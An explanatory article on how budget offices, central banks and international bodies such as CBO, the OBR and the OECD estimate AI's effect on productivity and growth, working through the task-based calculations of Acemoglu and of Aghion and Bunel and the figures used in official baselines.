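# How official macroeconomic forecasters build AI into their projections

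## What an official forecast is and where AI enters it

An official macroeconomic forecast is a set of projections for growth, employment, inflation, interest rates and public debt that a public body publishes to guide decisions on taxes, spending or interest rates. Forecasters now have to decide what number, if any, to include for the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on the economy. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, includes an extra 0.1 percentage points (pp) a year of productivity growth. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), Britain's equivalent, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), expects 0.2 pp a year by the medium term but describes the scale and timing of any effect as highly uncertain. Columbia Gorge News reported that Douglas Elmendorf, a former head of CBO, would use a bigger number than CBO does,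 though he added, "I don't think anybody can know". Some of these institutions also use machine learning to help them make predictions, which is separate from how much they expect AI to change the economy.

### Who forecasts, how far ahead and for what

Central banks forecast two or three years ahead, roughly how long a change in interest rates takes to work through to prices. In November 2025, for instance, the Bank of England's central scenario had inflation returning to its 2% target in the last quarter of 2027 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). AI has quickly become a bigger topic at these banks. The minutes of the June 2026 rate-setting meeting at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, mention AI more than 20 times, compared with one mention a year earlier, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026).

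Budget offices need to forecast further ahead. The OBR forecasts five years, at present to 2031-32, because the law requires it to judge whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal targets. The main target is a surplus on the current budget (revenue minus day-to-day spending) in 2029-30. In October 2026 the OBR expected the government to meet it with £15 billion to spare, a thin margin when revenue and spending will each exceed £1.5 trillion by the end of the forecast. CBO forecasts ten years and also publishes a thirty-year outlook. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025) explains that the agency uses the economic forecast mainly as an input to its budget projections and its analyses of proposed laws. The OBR's long-run work on public debt covers about fifty years.

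Treasuries and presidents' offices make their own forecasts, which can differ greatly from independent ones. CBO expects the US economy to grow by 1.8% a year through 2036, while the administration expects 3.0%, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts the world economy about five years ahead in its *World Economic Outlook*, and national forecasters use it in their own projections. The OBR takes its path for global growth from the IMF. In its July 2026 update, the IMF said the growth and adoption of AI were partly offsetting that year's energy shock. The IMF's judgement about AI therefore affects the British forecast through world demand, alongside the OBR's own judgement about British productivity.

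Forecasters with longer horizons have to assume more about AI's effects. A central bank can set interest rates for 2027 without estimating how productive AI will make offices in 2035, but CBO has to publish a growth rate for 2035 even if it thinks the evidence is weak.

### Baselines and scenarios

The baseline is the single central projection on which budgets or policy decisions rest. The OBR calls it the central forecast. CBO (2026) defines its baseline as what the budget and the economy would look like over ten years if tax and spending laws generally stayed the same. CBO applies this rule strictly, so its baseline includes changes already scheduled in law. Betz gives the example of the cap on the deduction for state and local taxes, which drops from $40,000 in 2025 to $10,000 after 2029.

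Forecasters aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes for everything except the law, as CBO (2026) does in its January update. That range is wide, and CBO sees roughly a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5% and 3.9% (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). An AI effect of 0.1 pp would be too small to notice in any single year, and it belongs in the baseline only because it recurs.

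A baseline that leaves AI out still implies an estimate of its effect, which depends on how the forecaster projects everything else. Betz reports that, as of July 2025, CBO started from a weighted average of productivity growth over the past 25 years, then adjusted for the effects of policies or economic changes that depart significantly from those years. That average already reflects the internet, smartphones and earlier forms of automation. Under this method, an explicit figure for AI is an estimate of how much more it will add than new technologies usually do, so AI's total contribution could be larger.

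A scenario is an alternative projection based on different stated assumptions, usually without an assigned probability. *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (The Irish Times, 2025) gives an example. CBO's baseline had US federal debt reaching 156% of GDP in 2055, while an alternative with productivity growing 0.5 percentage points a year faster had it reaching 113%. The newspaper's columnist added AI as the reason for the faster growth, but the debt calculation is the same whatever the cause.

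Whether forecasters put an uncertain technology like AI in the baseline or in a scenario matters because a finance minister can spend money that appears in the baseline, but not money that appears only in a scenario. The OBR has published both kinds of figure. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR's central forecast includes 0.2 pp a year from AI, while its separate analysis allowed for as much as 0.8 pp within ten years.

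### The arithmetic of growth

Most of a medium-term forecast depends on potential output, the output an economy can sustain without pushing inflation up or down. The OBR's *Forecasting potential output* ranks it as the most important determinant of long-term economic prospects. Forecasters build it up from an identity. Output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour, and when two quantities multiply, their growth rates (if small) add:

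output growth = growth in hours + labour productivity growth

Labour productivity here means output per hour. CBO usually uses output per potential worker instead, so its productivity figures are not directly comparable with the OBR's.

The second step splits labour productivity growth into its sources. In the standard growth model, output is Y = A × K^α × H^(1−α), where K is capital, H is hours, and α is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Dividing both sides by H gives Y/H = A × (K/H)^α, and in growth rates:

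labour productivity growth = TFP growth + capital share × capital deepening

Capital deepening is growth in capital per hour worked. It is multiplied by the capital share because 1% more capital per hour raises output by much less than 1%. If the capital share is one third, output rises by about a third of 1%. Total factor productivity (TFP), the A in the formula, is not observed directly but is the growth that remains after counting labour and capital. RAND, a research institute, also separates out improvements in the quality of labour, which the two-part version above includes in TFP.

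In the OBR's October 2026 forecast, labour supply grows by about a third of 1% a year in the medium term, and trend productivity growth reaches 1.1% in 2031. Together they give potential growth of a little over 1.4%, which the OBR rounds to about 1½%. TFP growth reaches 0.8% in 2030, so roughly 0.3 pp of the productivity growth must come from capital deepening. If the capital share is one third, capital per hour has to grow by about 0.9% a year. The OBR attributes 0.2 pp of productivity growth in 2031, nearly a fifth of the total, to AI. Without it, productivity growth would be 0.9% and potential growth a little over 1.2%.

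The formula also shows why estimates of AI's effects on TFP and on labour productivity are not interchangeable. Higher TFP makes capital more profitable, so firms invest more. In the long run of the standard model, capital grows as fast as output, so a TFP gain of 0.2 pp a year becomes a labour productivity gain of 0.2 ÷ (1 − ⅓), or 0.3 pp.

Actual output can stay above or below potential for some years. The output gap is the difference between them, as a percentage of potential. The OBR estimates that Britain's gap was −1.0% at the start of 2026, when the economy had spare capacity, and +2.1% at the start of 2022, when it was overheating. According to its *Labour market* page, the OBR typically assumes that once the gap closes, GDP grows in line with potential output for the rest of the forecast. A projection therefore depends on spending in its first years and on supply in later ones, and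 AI affects both.

### Five ways in

AI can change a forecaster's numbers for investment demand, share prices, household wealth, prices, interest rates, productivity and employment. These change at different times.

Investment comes first, because firms can't use AI on a large scale until data centres are built and equipped. In a Federal Reserve staff note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) describe the usual order for technologies that spread through a whole economy: capability rises and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, and then measurable productivity gains follow. Investment is already large, and the Minneapolis Fed cites a projection that the five biggest data-centre investors will spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027. GDP includes investment when it takes place, so a building boom can raise GDP before AI has made any of its users more productive.

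Imports reduce the amount that investment adds to GDP. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, $60 million of it on foreign-made servers and $40 million on local construction and installation. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. In the US data, Soto and colleagues find that imports of computers and parts offset much of the gross investment in the quarters when those imports jumped. Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising, which matters for anyone extrapolating from the boom. If the company spends the same $100 million in the same way the following year, GDP stays at the higher level but does not grow further.

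Expectations about AI can raise spending before any productivity gains arrive. Musalem (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, said in the speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that high AI share prices are already helping to lift consumer spending. The Chicago Fed reports that its president, Austan Goolsbee, has argued that people who expect faster productivity growth have a reason to spend some of the gains in advance. Forecasters deal with these effects partly by convention. The OBR assumes that share prices grow in line with nominal GDP, which keeps both a continued AI rally and a crash out of its baseline, and it lists a fall in highly valued foreign markets as a risk.

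AI's early effect has been to raise prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, another Federal Reserve staff study, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report sharp price rises for data-centre inputs such as memory chips, as well as higher software prices. They judge the combined effect large enough to raise headline US inflation, but note that higher productivity could later restrain inflation by changing firms' costs. AI can also affect interest rates, through the central bank's response to inflation and because AI companies compete with governments and other borrowers for funds. The OBR reports that some commentators count this competition among the reasons government bond yields rose during 2026. Economists also debate whether AI will raise the neutral interest rate, the real rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy.

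Productivity is the entry that matters most for the later years of a forecast, and it is the hardest to observe. A data centre adds to capital deepening once it is running, while a lawyer who uses an AI model to draft a contract in half the time adds to output per hour without new equipment. Soto and colleagues warn that statisticians can easily credit one source with the other's gains, and AI's contribution may be scattered across all the industries that buy it as a service. CBO nonetheless projects that generative AI will support productivity as soon as 2027 and 2028, as one of the forces sustaining growth in those years, and will continue to do so as adoption widens.

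Employment affects output through the hours term of the identity, so job losses can offset a productivity gain. If AI raises output per hour by 0.5% but total hours fall by 0.5% because displaced workers find no other work, output is almost unchanged. To turn a productivity estimate into a GDP forecast, a forecaster therefore has to estimate how many of the displaced hours will move to other work.

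When AI spending raises GDP before potential output increases, the output gap rises. A forecaster who mistakes that early growth for a rise in potential output will project it forward for years and see spare capacity where there is none.

### Growth effects and level effects

Claims about AI and the economy can describe a growth effect or a level effect, which are easy to confuse. A growth effect is an addition to the annual growth rate, in percentage points (pp) a year. A level effect is how much higher output is at a given date than it would have been without AI. Growth effects compound into level effects, so an extra 0.1 pp a year for ten years leaves output about 1% higher, and an extra 0.8 pp a year leaves it about 8% higher.

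| Extra growth each year | Output after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 pp | +0.5% | +1.0% | +3.0% |
| 0.2 pp | +1.0% | +2.0% | +6.2% |
| 0.5 pp | +2.5% | +5.1% | +16.1% |
| 0.8 pp | +4.1% | +8.3% | +27.0% |

The table assumes that the full effect starts at once, which few forecasters believe. Bloomberg reported that the OBR's 0.8 pp was an upper figure for what AI might add within a decade, with most of the effect in the second half of the decade. If the boost builds up in equal steps, from 0.08 pp in the first year to 0.8 pp in the tenth, output is about 4.5% higher after ten years instead of 8.3%. After five years, where the OBR's forecast ends, output is only 1.2% higher.

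A growth effect can also be temporary. If AI makes every office permanently 8% more productive and firms take ten years to adopt it, growth is faster for those ten years and then returns to its old rate, but output stays 8% higher. If AI also speeds up research and so keeps raising productivity, the faster growth continues. Over a ten-year baseline the two cases can look identical, but by the end of a thirty-year debt projection, output is 8% higher in the first case and 27% higher in the second, if the extra 0.8 percentage points of annual growth last throughout.

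## Estimating AI's productivity effect task by task

Many official figures for AI's effect on productivity start from the same method. The forecaster treats the economy as a list of tasks, estimates how many of them AI will do or speed up, and multiplies by the cost saved on each. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the method to AI in 2024 and estimated a total productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years. Within months, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. Both calculations are short enough to do by hand, so readers can see exactly which inputs account for the difference.

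### From one task to the whole economy

The method relies on Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. When an activity becomes cheaper, TFP for the whole economy rises by roughly that activity's share of GDP times the proportion of its cost saved. Added up over all the tasks that AI changes, this gives:

TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

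If bookkeeping accounts for 1% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 20%, TFP rises by about 0.2%. The forecaster does not need to know where the bookkeepers go next. In a competitive economy, workers and machines already earn about what they could produce elsewhere, so moving a few of them adds little to the original saving. This rule, known as Hulten's theorem, is an approximation for small changes and may fail for very large ones.

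The formula also lets forecasters avoid deciding whether AI replaces workers or helps them. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, the published version of the 2024 paper) shows that the formula covers both cases as long as the effect comes from making tasks cheaper.

Nobody measures either quantity in the formula directly, so Acemoglu breaks each of them in two. The affected share of GDP is task exposure multiplied by the share of exposed tasks that firms will find profitable to hand to AI within ten years. The cost saving is the labour saved on each task multiplied by labour's share of the cost:

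TFP gain ≈ task exposure × share profitable × labour saving × labour's share of cost

### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison of forecasts, lists the four numbers Acemoglu used: 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%.

The 20% figure for task exposure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who had people go through a US database of the tasks in each occupation and judge which ones a language model could make much faster.

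The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, by Svanberg and colleagues. They found that, at the costs of the time, US firms would profit from using it in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies that share to AI in general.

The 27% labour saving is the average gain from two experiments. Noy and Zhang found a gain of 40% from using ChatGPT for professional writing, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gain of 14% from an AI assistant in customer service at a US firm.

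Labour makes up the remaining 53.5% of a task's cost. AI saves workers' time but not rent or equipment, so only the labour cost can fall.

The multiplication then takes three steps:

- 20% × 23% = 4.6% of GDP affected
- 27% × 53.5% = 14.4% of the cost of those tasks saved
- 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% more TFP after ten years

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year over the decade. Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check, while much of the work AI would affect later depends on context and has no clear measure of success. He therefore lowered his estimate of the ten-year gain to less than 0.55% in the 2024 version of the paper.

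The estimate leaves out any effect of AI on scientific research, because Acemoglu thinks AI is unlikely to produce large scientific advances within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, treats science as probably the most important channel, since faster research can speed up further research. The omission is serious for a thirty-year projection but matters less for the first five or ten years, because discoveries need testing and investment before they raise output. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, also leave research out of their estimate. They note, for example, that AI can propose millions of new materials, but laboratories still have to check each one.

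### The same formula with different inputs

Aghion and Bunel accept the formula but dispute Acemoglu's inputs. The table starts from his total of 0.66% and replaces his inputs with theirs, first one at a time and then cumulatively.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes | Ten-year TFP gain with this and all earlier changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task exposure | 20% | 60% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
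| Share profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Labour saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The final 6.8% is equivalent to 0.68 percentage points a year. The new figure for exposure triples the result, the one for profitability roughly doubles it, and the one for labour saving adds about half again. Because the inputs are multiplied together, these three moderate disagreements produce a tenfold difference. The change in labour's share has little effect and does not reflect a disagreement, because Aghion and Bunel kept the 57% from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper, in which the total was 0.71%.

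Exposure is the most important input and has the weakest support. Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who assessed the abilities that jobs require rather than the tasks they involve. Studies that score tasks give 18.5% to 20%. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compilation of estimates, lists an intermediate figure from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, with 40% of labour income exposed. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that 60% is a share of tasks, not of GDP, and assume that the two are similar. A broad measure of exposure also includes tasks on which AI helps only a little, yet the formula applies to all of them the 40% saving that experimenters found in writing and coding. Using 60% and 40% together therefore probably overstates the productivity effect, even if each figure is defensible alone.

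Their case on profitability is much stronger. Using Svanberg's 23% for the whole decade amounts to assuming that AI will not get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if costs fall by 22% a year, the rate Besiroglu and Hobbhahn measured for computing, about half of the exposed tasks become profitable within ten years. If costs halve every year, about 80% do.

The estimates of labour saving differ because of two choices about a few experiments. Acemoglu leaves out a study by Peng and colleagues, who found a 56% gain in programming, because he considers the task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel include it. They also use a gain of about 25% for customer service instead of 14%, because workers improved during their first months with the assistant. The three results they use average 40%.

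Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by using the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for every input. Acemoglu's estimate is at the very bottom of that range.

As a check, the task-based estimate is compared with productivity growth during earlier technology booms. Annual labour productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 percentage points as factories electrified, from 1.8% before the First World War to 3.1% in 1921–1932. In the United States it rose by 0.8 points, from 1.4% to 2.2%, when firms took up computers and the internet after 1995. The task formula's result is closer to these figures than it first appears, because 0.68 points of total factor productivity growth is equivalent to about 1 point of labour productivity growth when the capital share is one third. But the comparison assumes that AI is like the technologies that produced a boom.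 It also attributes the whole acceleration to the technology, although other things changed at the same time.

### The OECD's sectors and adoption paths

Neither calculation describes how AI spreads from firm to firm, or why it should help Luxembourg more than Mexico. Economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly rich member countries, have added both. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth*, began with the United States, and later papers extended the method to the G7 and then to all OECD and G20 countries. In the latest of them, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, calculate for every sector in every country:

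TFP gain over ten years = gain per task × task exposure × rise in adoption

The gain per task is 30% in every sector, the average of the three most precise experimental results. Exposure, on the narrower of two measures, averages 52% of tasks in information and communication services and 48% in finance, but only 10% to 20% in construction. Adoption is the share of firms that use AI in their core business, and it replaces Acemoglu's share of profitable tasks.

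The OECD economists leave labour's share of cost out of the formula. They reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer sooner, so they count the whole gain as total factor productivity. This makes the result almost twice as large as Acemoglu's treatment would give with the same inputs.

The economists assume that AI adoption will follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. They base their slow, medium and fast paths on earlier technologies. Ten years after an easy-to-use version of each technology appeared, electricity had reached 23% of US firms, computers and the internet about 40%, and mobile phones 60% of individuals. Each country's path starts from its current adoption rate. In 2024, this rate averaged about 4% of firms across the OECD and ranged from 0.2% in Mexico to 7% in Ireland.

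If half of an economy's tasks are exposed and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, the gain is 30% × 50% × 40% = 6% over ten years, or 0.6 pp of TFP growth a year. The OECD economists multiply this by 1.5 to allow for the investment that higher TFP attracts, which gives 0.9 pp of labour productivity growth a year. Including Acemoglu's labour share in the formula would lower that to about 0.5 pp.

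Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimate how much AI adds to labour productivity growth. The 2026 paper estimates the effect on real income per person, which also depends on the prices a country pays for imports and gets for its exports.

| Adoption path | AI capabilities assumed | G7, labour productivity (2025 paper) | OECD countries, real income per person (2026 paper) |
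|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Language models of 2023 | 0.2 to 0.4 pp a year | 0.03 to 0.4 pp a year |
| Medium | The same models with added software | 0.5 to 1.0 pp a year | 0.1 to 0.95 pp a year |
| Fast | The same models with added software | 0.8 to 1.3 pp a year | 0.2 to 1.2 pp a year |

The ranges within each row reflect differences between countries. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top because finance, software and professional services make up a large share of their economies and their firms adopt AI quickly. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. Adoption explains more of the gap than industry mix does. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even those that gain least would add about 0.7 pp a year to labour productivity growth instead of 0.1.

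Trade spreads some of AI's benefit across countries, because AI lowers the price of imported services. In some Latin American and eastern European countries, cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain. But a country that doesn't adopt AI itself gains little. In *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues simulate one country at a time going without AI while all the others use it. The typical OECD country then gains only about 0.03 pp a year, because its exporters become less competitive against cheaper foreign rivals.

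The country estimates depend heavily on survey data that often do not exist. For countries without comparable surveys, the economists predict current adoption from internet access, skills and innovation. This method puts adoption in India at 0.04% of firms, while informal surveys put it about 50% above the American level. The paper therefore presents a low and a high case for India and for China. An input that can be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred is of little use to a forecaster. Even among rich countries, the British and Japanese starting points in the 2025 paper are imputed.

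The OECD gave a narrower range in its *Economic Outlook* of 4 December 2026, saying that AI could raise productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year if people use it more widely and intensively than now, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The OECD presented this as a reason growth might exceed its projection.

Filippucci and colleagues warn against simply adding their estimates to an existing growth projection, because such projections, like CBO's, usually already include some technological progress.

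### Inputs from 2023 and newer evidence

AI has changed a lot since researchers produced most of these inputs, and the exposure scores are the oldest. Even the OECD's fast scenario rates tasks by what the language models of 2023 could do, with or without extra software built around them. Including that software raises the exposed share of tasks from 20% to just over 30% in India, and from 40% to 60% in Luxembourg. Companies now sell AI agents that operate other software and complete many steps unaided, so the measure that includes extra software is the better guide to the next ten years, though it is probably still too low for office work. The scores for physical work are less outdated because they leave robots out.

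The scoring is cautious in another way. Raters counted a task as exposed only if AI could make it at least 50% faster, so tasks that AI would speed up by a fifth or a third do not count. The OECD formula then credits each exposed task with a gain of 30%.

Costs have fallen faster than Acemoglu's 23% implies, but how much faster depends on the measure. According to Feng (2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* ("What AI risks does the global economy face?"), the OECD's December outlook found that the computing power of leading AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year. That means the cost of a given calculation falls by about a third each year, which on Svanberg's scale would make between 50% and 80% of exposed tasks profitable to automate within ten years. The full cost of data-centre infrastructure, adjusted for quality, has fallen by only 20% since 2023. Filippucci and colleagues cite figures showing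 that the price firms pay for a model of a given quality dropped by about 80% in two years. All three measures leave out what a firm spends on preparing data, training staff and changing routines, which may be the larger expense for many firms.

Newer experiments on worker speed have mostly found gains at least as large as those in early experiments. In legal work, Schwarcz and colleagues measured improvements of 34% to 140%, depending on the task. But experiments tend to overstate a whole firm's gains, because researchers choose tasks that suit AI and participants have nothing else to do. Challapally and colleagues found that many companies try AI but few get beyond pilot projects. The OECD economists therefore kept their 30% figure, which seems a reasonable compromise. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* describes clear signs of such gains in national statistics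 as hard to detect.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. The share of businesses using AI rose by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the EU and the United States. If that growth continues along an S-curve, about 60% of firms will have adopted AI within ten years, which matches the OECD's fast path rather than its central, medium one. But the December outlook reports that fewer than 10% of people use AI every day and that most firms using it have not yet reorganised their work around it. As a precedent, Aghion and Bunel recall that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to be rearranged around small electric motors.

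Replacing only the two most outdated of Acemoglu's inputs roughly triples his estimate. With exposure raised by half, to 30%, and the profitable share at 50%, his formula gives 30% × 50% × 27% × 53.5% = 2.2% over ten years. That is 0.22 pp of TFP growth a year and about 0.33 pp of labour productivity growth, inside the OECD's December range. Acemoglu's figure now looks more like a lower bound than a central estimate.

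More ambitious inputs produce much larger estimates. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, sets out three scenarios to 2030. For the most extreme, MIT Stone Center lists exposure of 50%, use in 60% of cases and a far larger saving on each task, which together add 2.1 pp a year to TFP growth. The mildest adds 0.12 pp a year. Acemoglu's small result therefore comes from his inputs rather than from the formula.

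### Totals, rates and other confusions

The most common mistake is to read a ten-year total as an annual rate. When Acemoglu's draft appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen explained in a blog post, also called *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that the 0.71% was for the whole decade. An annual rate of 0.71% would leave productivity about 7% higher after ten years, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's result, so the wrong figure looks believable.

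Converting annual rates into totals can also mislead. *AI and future growth* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, converts an OECD estimate for the United States into a GDP gain of 13%, or $4.16 trillion, after ten years. The arithmetic is correct, but 13% corresponds to 1.3 percentage points a year, which is the top of the OECD's range and assumes that firms adopt AI as fast as people adopted mobile phones.

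Estimates also differ in when they start and how many years they cover. Goldman Sachs's estimate of just under 1.5 percentage points a year applies to the ten years after AI has come into wide use, so a forecaster cannot use it for next year. Korinek and colleagues' mildest scenario and Acemoglu's paper both give a total of about 0.7%, but the first covers six years and the second ten.

TFP and labour productivity are just as easy to mix up, because authors often write only "productivity". *Miracle or Myth* gives the same effect in both measures, as 0.25 to 0.6 pp a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 pp for labour productivity. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 pp for TFP is practically equal, once converted to labour productivity, to the 1 pp that the OECD's medium path gives for the most favourably placed G7 countries. Comparing the two figures without converting them makes the OECD look more optimistic.

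Exposure measures the share of work that AI could speed up, whether or not firms use it. Luxembourg's 60% would be the same if no firm there used AI. In Korinek and colleagues' mildest scenario, AI could affect 20% of tasks, but Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that it does only 4% of them by 2030.

Surveys of AI use also need care, since a firm where someone occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot may count as a user. In 2024 about 14% of European firms used AI in some way, but only about 3% used it in their core business. The American figures were 9% and 4%. A forecaster would therefore put Europe ahead of the United States using the broader measure, but behind it using the narrower one.

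## The figures that budget offices and treasuries use

Researchers' estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth range from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point a year, and a budget office has to choose one number for its baseline. CBO chose 0.1 and the OBR 0.2. Both figures are near the bottom of the range, but they differ in kind from Acemoglu's and the OECD's estimates because they are adjustments to a productivity forecast based largely on past data. The total effect each office expects from AI therefore depends on what those data already include.

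### CBO's tenth of a percentage point

CBO's figure of 0.1 percentage points comes from its February 2026 baseline and, according to AEI, covers 2026 to 2036. CBO (2026) projects a deficit of $3.1 trillion in 2036, or 6.7% of GDP, which implies GDP of about $46 trillion. The 1% that AI adds to output over ten years would be worth about $460 billion in that year.

CBO ties the gain to adoption, so its assumption could be wrong if firms take up AI faster or more slowly than CBO expects, or if they gain more or less from using it.

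The boost from AI is hard to see in the GDP forecast because other changes offset it. In its January update, CBO (2026) lists AI among the forces supporting growth in 2027 and 2028, along with extra labour supply and investment from the 2025 reconciliation act, a large tax and spending law. But the act's boost to demand fades in those years, and lower immigration slows the growth of the labour force, so CBO forecasts growth of 1.8% a year. In later years, population ageing continues to hold back the labour supply. CBO's growth forecast for the years after 2026 is therefore much the same as the one it published in January 2025, even though the agency expects AI to raise productivity.

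CBO expects potential output to grow more slowly in the years when AI should be in widest use. Its slides show potential growth of 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8% from 2031 to 2036, which CBO attributes to slower productivity growth. An AI effect of 0.1 pp is too small to offset that slowdown. It is also small relative to the uncertainty in CBO's projections. The agency sees a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP growth (before adjusting for inflation) will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036, a range 24 times as wide as the AI effect.

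The figure will probably stay fixed between one full baseline and the next. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), published in May in reply to senators' written questions after director Phillip Swagel's March testimony to a Senate subcommittee, still used the February projections. CBO had estimated that foreign exporters absorbed about 5% of the cost of the tariffs, but newer research suggested that the share might have reached 10% to 15% by the end of 2025. In its reply on tariffs, CBO reported the newer range and said it would update its estimates as more information became available. It would presumably treat a surprising year for AI adoption the same way.

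### The White House's 3%

The US administration forecasts growth of 3.0% a year, while CBO forecasts 1.8%. Over ten years, the economy would grow by 34% on the administration's forecast and 20% on CBO's, so the administration's projected economy in 2036 is about 12% larger than CBO's.

The 3.0% is a forecast for the whole economy, and the headline rate does not show how much of the gap the White House attributes to AI. CBO already includes 0.1 pp from AI, so AI would need to add 1.3 pp a year in total to account for the entire gap, which is thirteen times CBO's figure and the top of the OECD's range for the G7. Accounting for half of the gap would take 0.7 pp a year. Several of the estimates in the previous section are at least that high, so AI could plausibly explain a large part of the gap, but only if the administration has chosen a figure from the optimistic half of the research.

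Slow growth in the labour supply makes annual output growth of 3.0% harder to reach. If total hours worked grow by 0.3% a year, because the population is ageing and fewer immigrants are arriving, productivity would have to grow by 2.7% a year for a decade. US productivity growth rose to 2.2% in the computer and internet boom after 1995, according to the figures Aghion and Bunel use.

Part of the gap comes from different policy assumptions. A president's budget forecast conventionally assumes that Congress will pass the president's policies, whereas CBO has to assume that current law stays in place. The two institutions could therefore publish different growth rates even if they agreed completely about AI.

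The administration has relied openly on AI in its case for lower interest rates. Lawder and Cowan, in a news report on CBO's projections, call AI's productivity gains a linchpin of that case and add that Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, had adopted it too. CBO's projections give it little support. A boost of 0.1 pp a year can do little to hold down inflation. CBO also expects interest rates to remain above their average of the past decade, because federal debt will be higher and productivity will grow faster than it did in those years. So CBO and the White House disagree about both the size of AI's effect and whether faster productivity growth raises or lowers interest rates.

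### The OBR's productivity review

The OBR arrived at its 0.2 pp figure during a review of the supply side of the British economy in the summer of 2025. The review led it to cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth in November, from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. On the same day, it published a briefing paper on its approach, *Forecasting productivity* (2025).

The OBR's old forecast assumed that TFP growth would return to halfway between its averages before and after the 2008 financial crisis. This rule did not require the OBR to take a view on AI or any other technology. Labour productivity grew by 2.1% a year in 1998–2007 and by 0.6% in 2010–2019, and the midpoint of those rates, 1.35%, is close to the old forecast of 1.3%.

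By 2025 the recovery that the rule implied was long overdue. On the official data of the time, output per hour had fallen by an average of 0.5% a year between the second quarters of 2023 and 2025. Measures that correct for problems in the survey of workers showed some growth, but no more than in the weak 2010s. The OBR concluded that the weakness probably reflected lasting changes in the economy and not just a series of shocks. But a month before the cut, Thwaites and Christensen (2025) had argued in *Trend setters*, an analysis for the Resolution Foundation think tank, that the most recent data contained, if anything, some good news.

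Instead of using the rule, the OBR weighed the forces likely to raise or lower productivity. Several are likely to lower it. Trade stopped growing as a share of British GDP after 2008, and the OBR expects that share to shrink because of new tariffs and the continuing effects of Brexit. Finance, manufacturing and information technology contribute less to productivity growth than they did before the financial crisis. More people will work in health and social care, where output per hour is relatively low. The OBR also lists climate change, the near-term costs of cutting emissions and slower growth in university entry. On the positive side, the effects of the pandemic and the energy crisis should fade, planning reforms should help, and AI should begin to raise productivity.

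The OBR expects AI's contribution to grow with adoption and to reach 0.2 pp a year by the end of the five-year forecast. It judges this boost to be smaller than the one computers and the internet gave Britain before 2008. If the contribution rises in equal steps from 0.04 pp in the first year to 0.2 pp in the fifth, output is about 0.6% higher at the end.

AI nevertheless accounts for much of the forecast rise in productivity growth. In the November projections that Moore reports, trend productivity growth rises from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030. If AI added almost nothing in 2026, the 0.2 percentage points it adds in 2030 make up two thirds of that rise. Without AI, growth in 2030 would be 0.8%, only 0.1 points higher than in 2026. The OBR's 1.0% was at the top end of the range of outside forecasts for Britain, including those of the Bank of England and the IMF, so a forecast without AI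 would have been less unusual.

Beyond the five-year forecast period, the OBR's November outlook says only that AI's impact could be larger and refers readers to an annex of the briefing paper. The 0.8 pp upper figure that Bloomberg reported is for this later period, so it does not conflict with the 0.2 pp in the central forecast.

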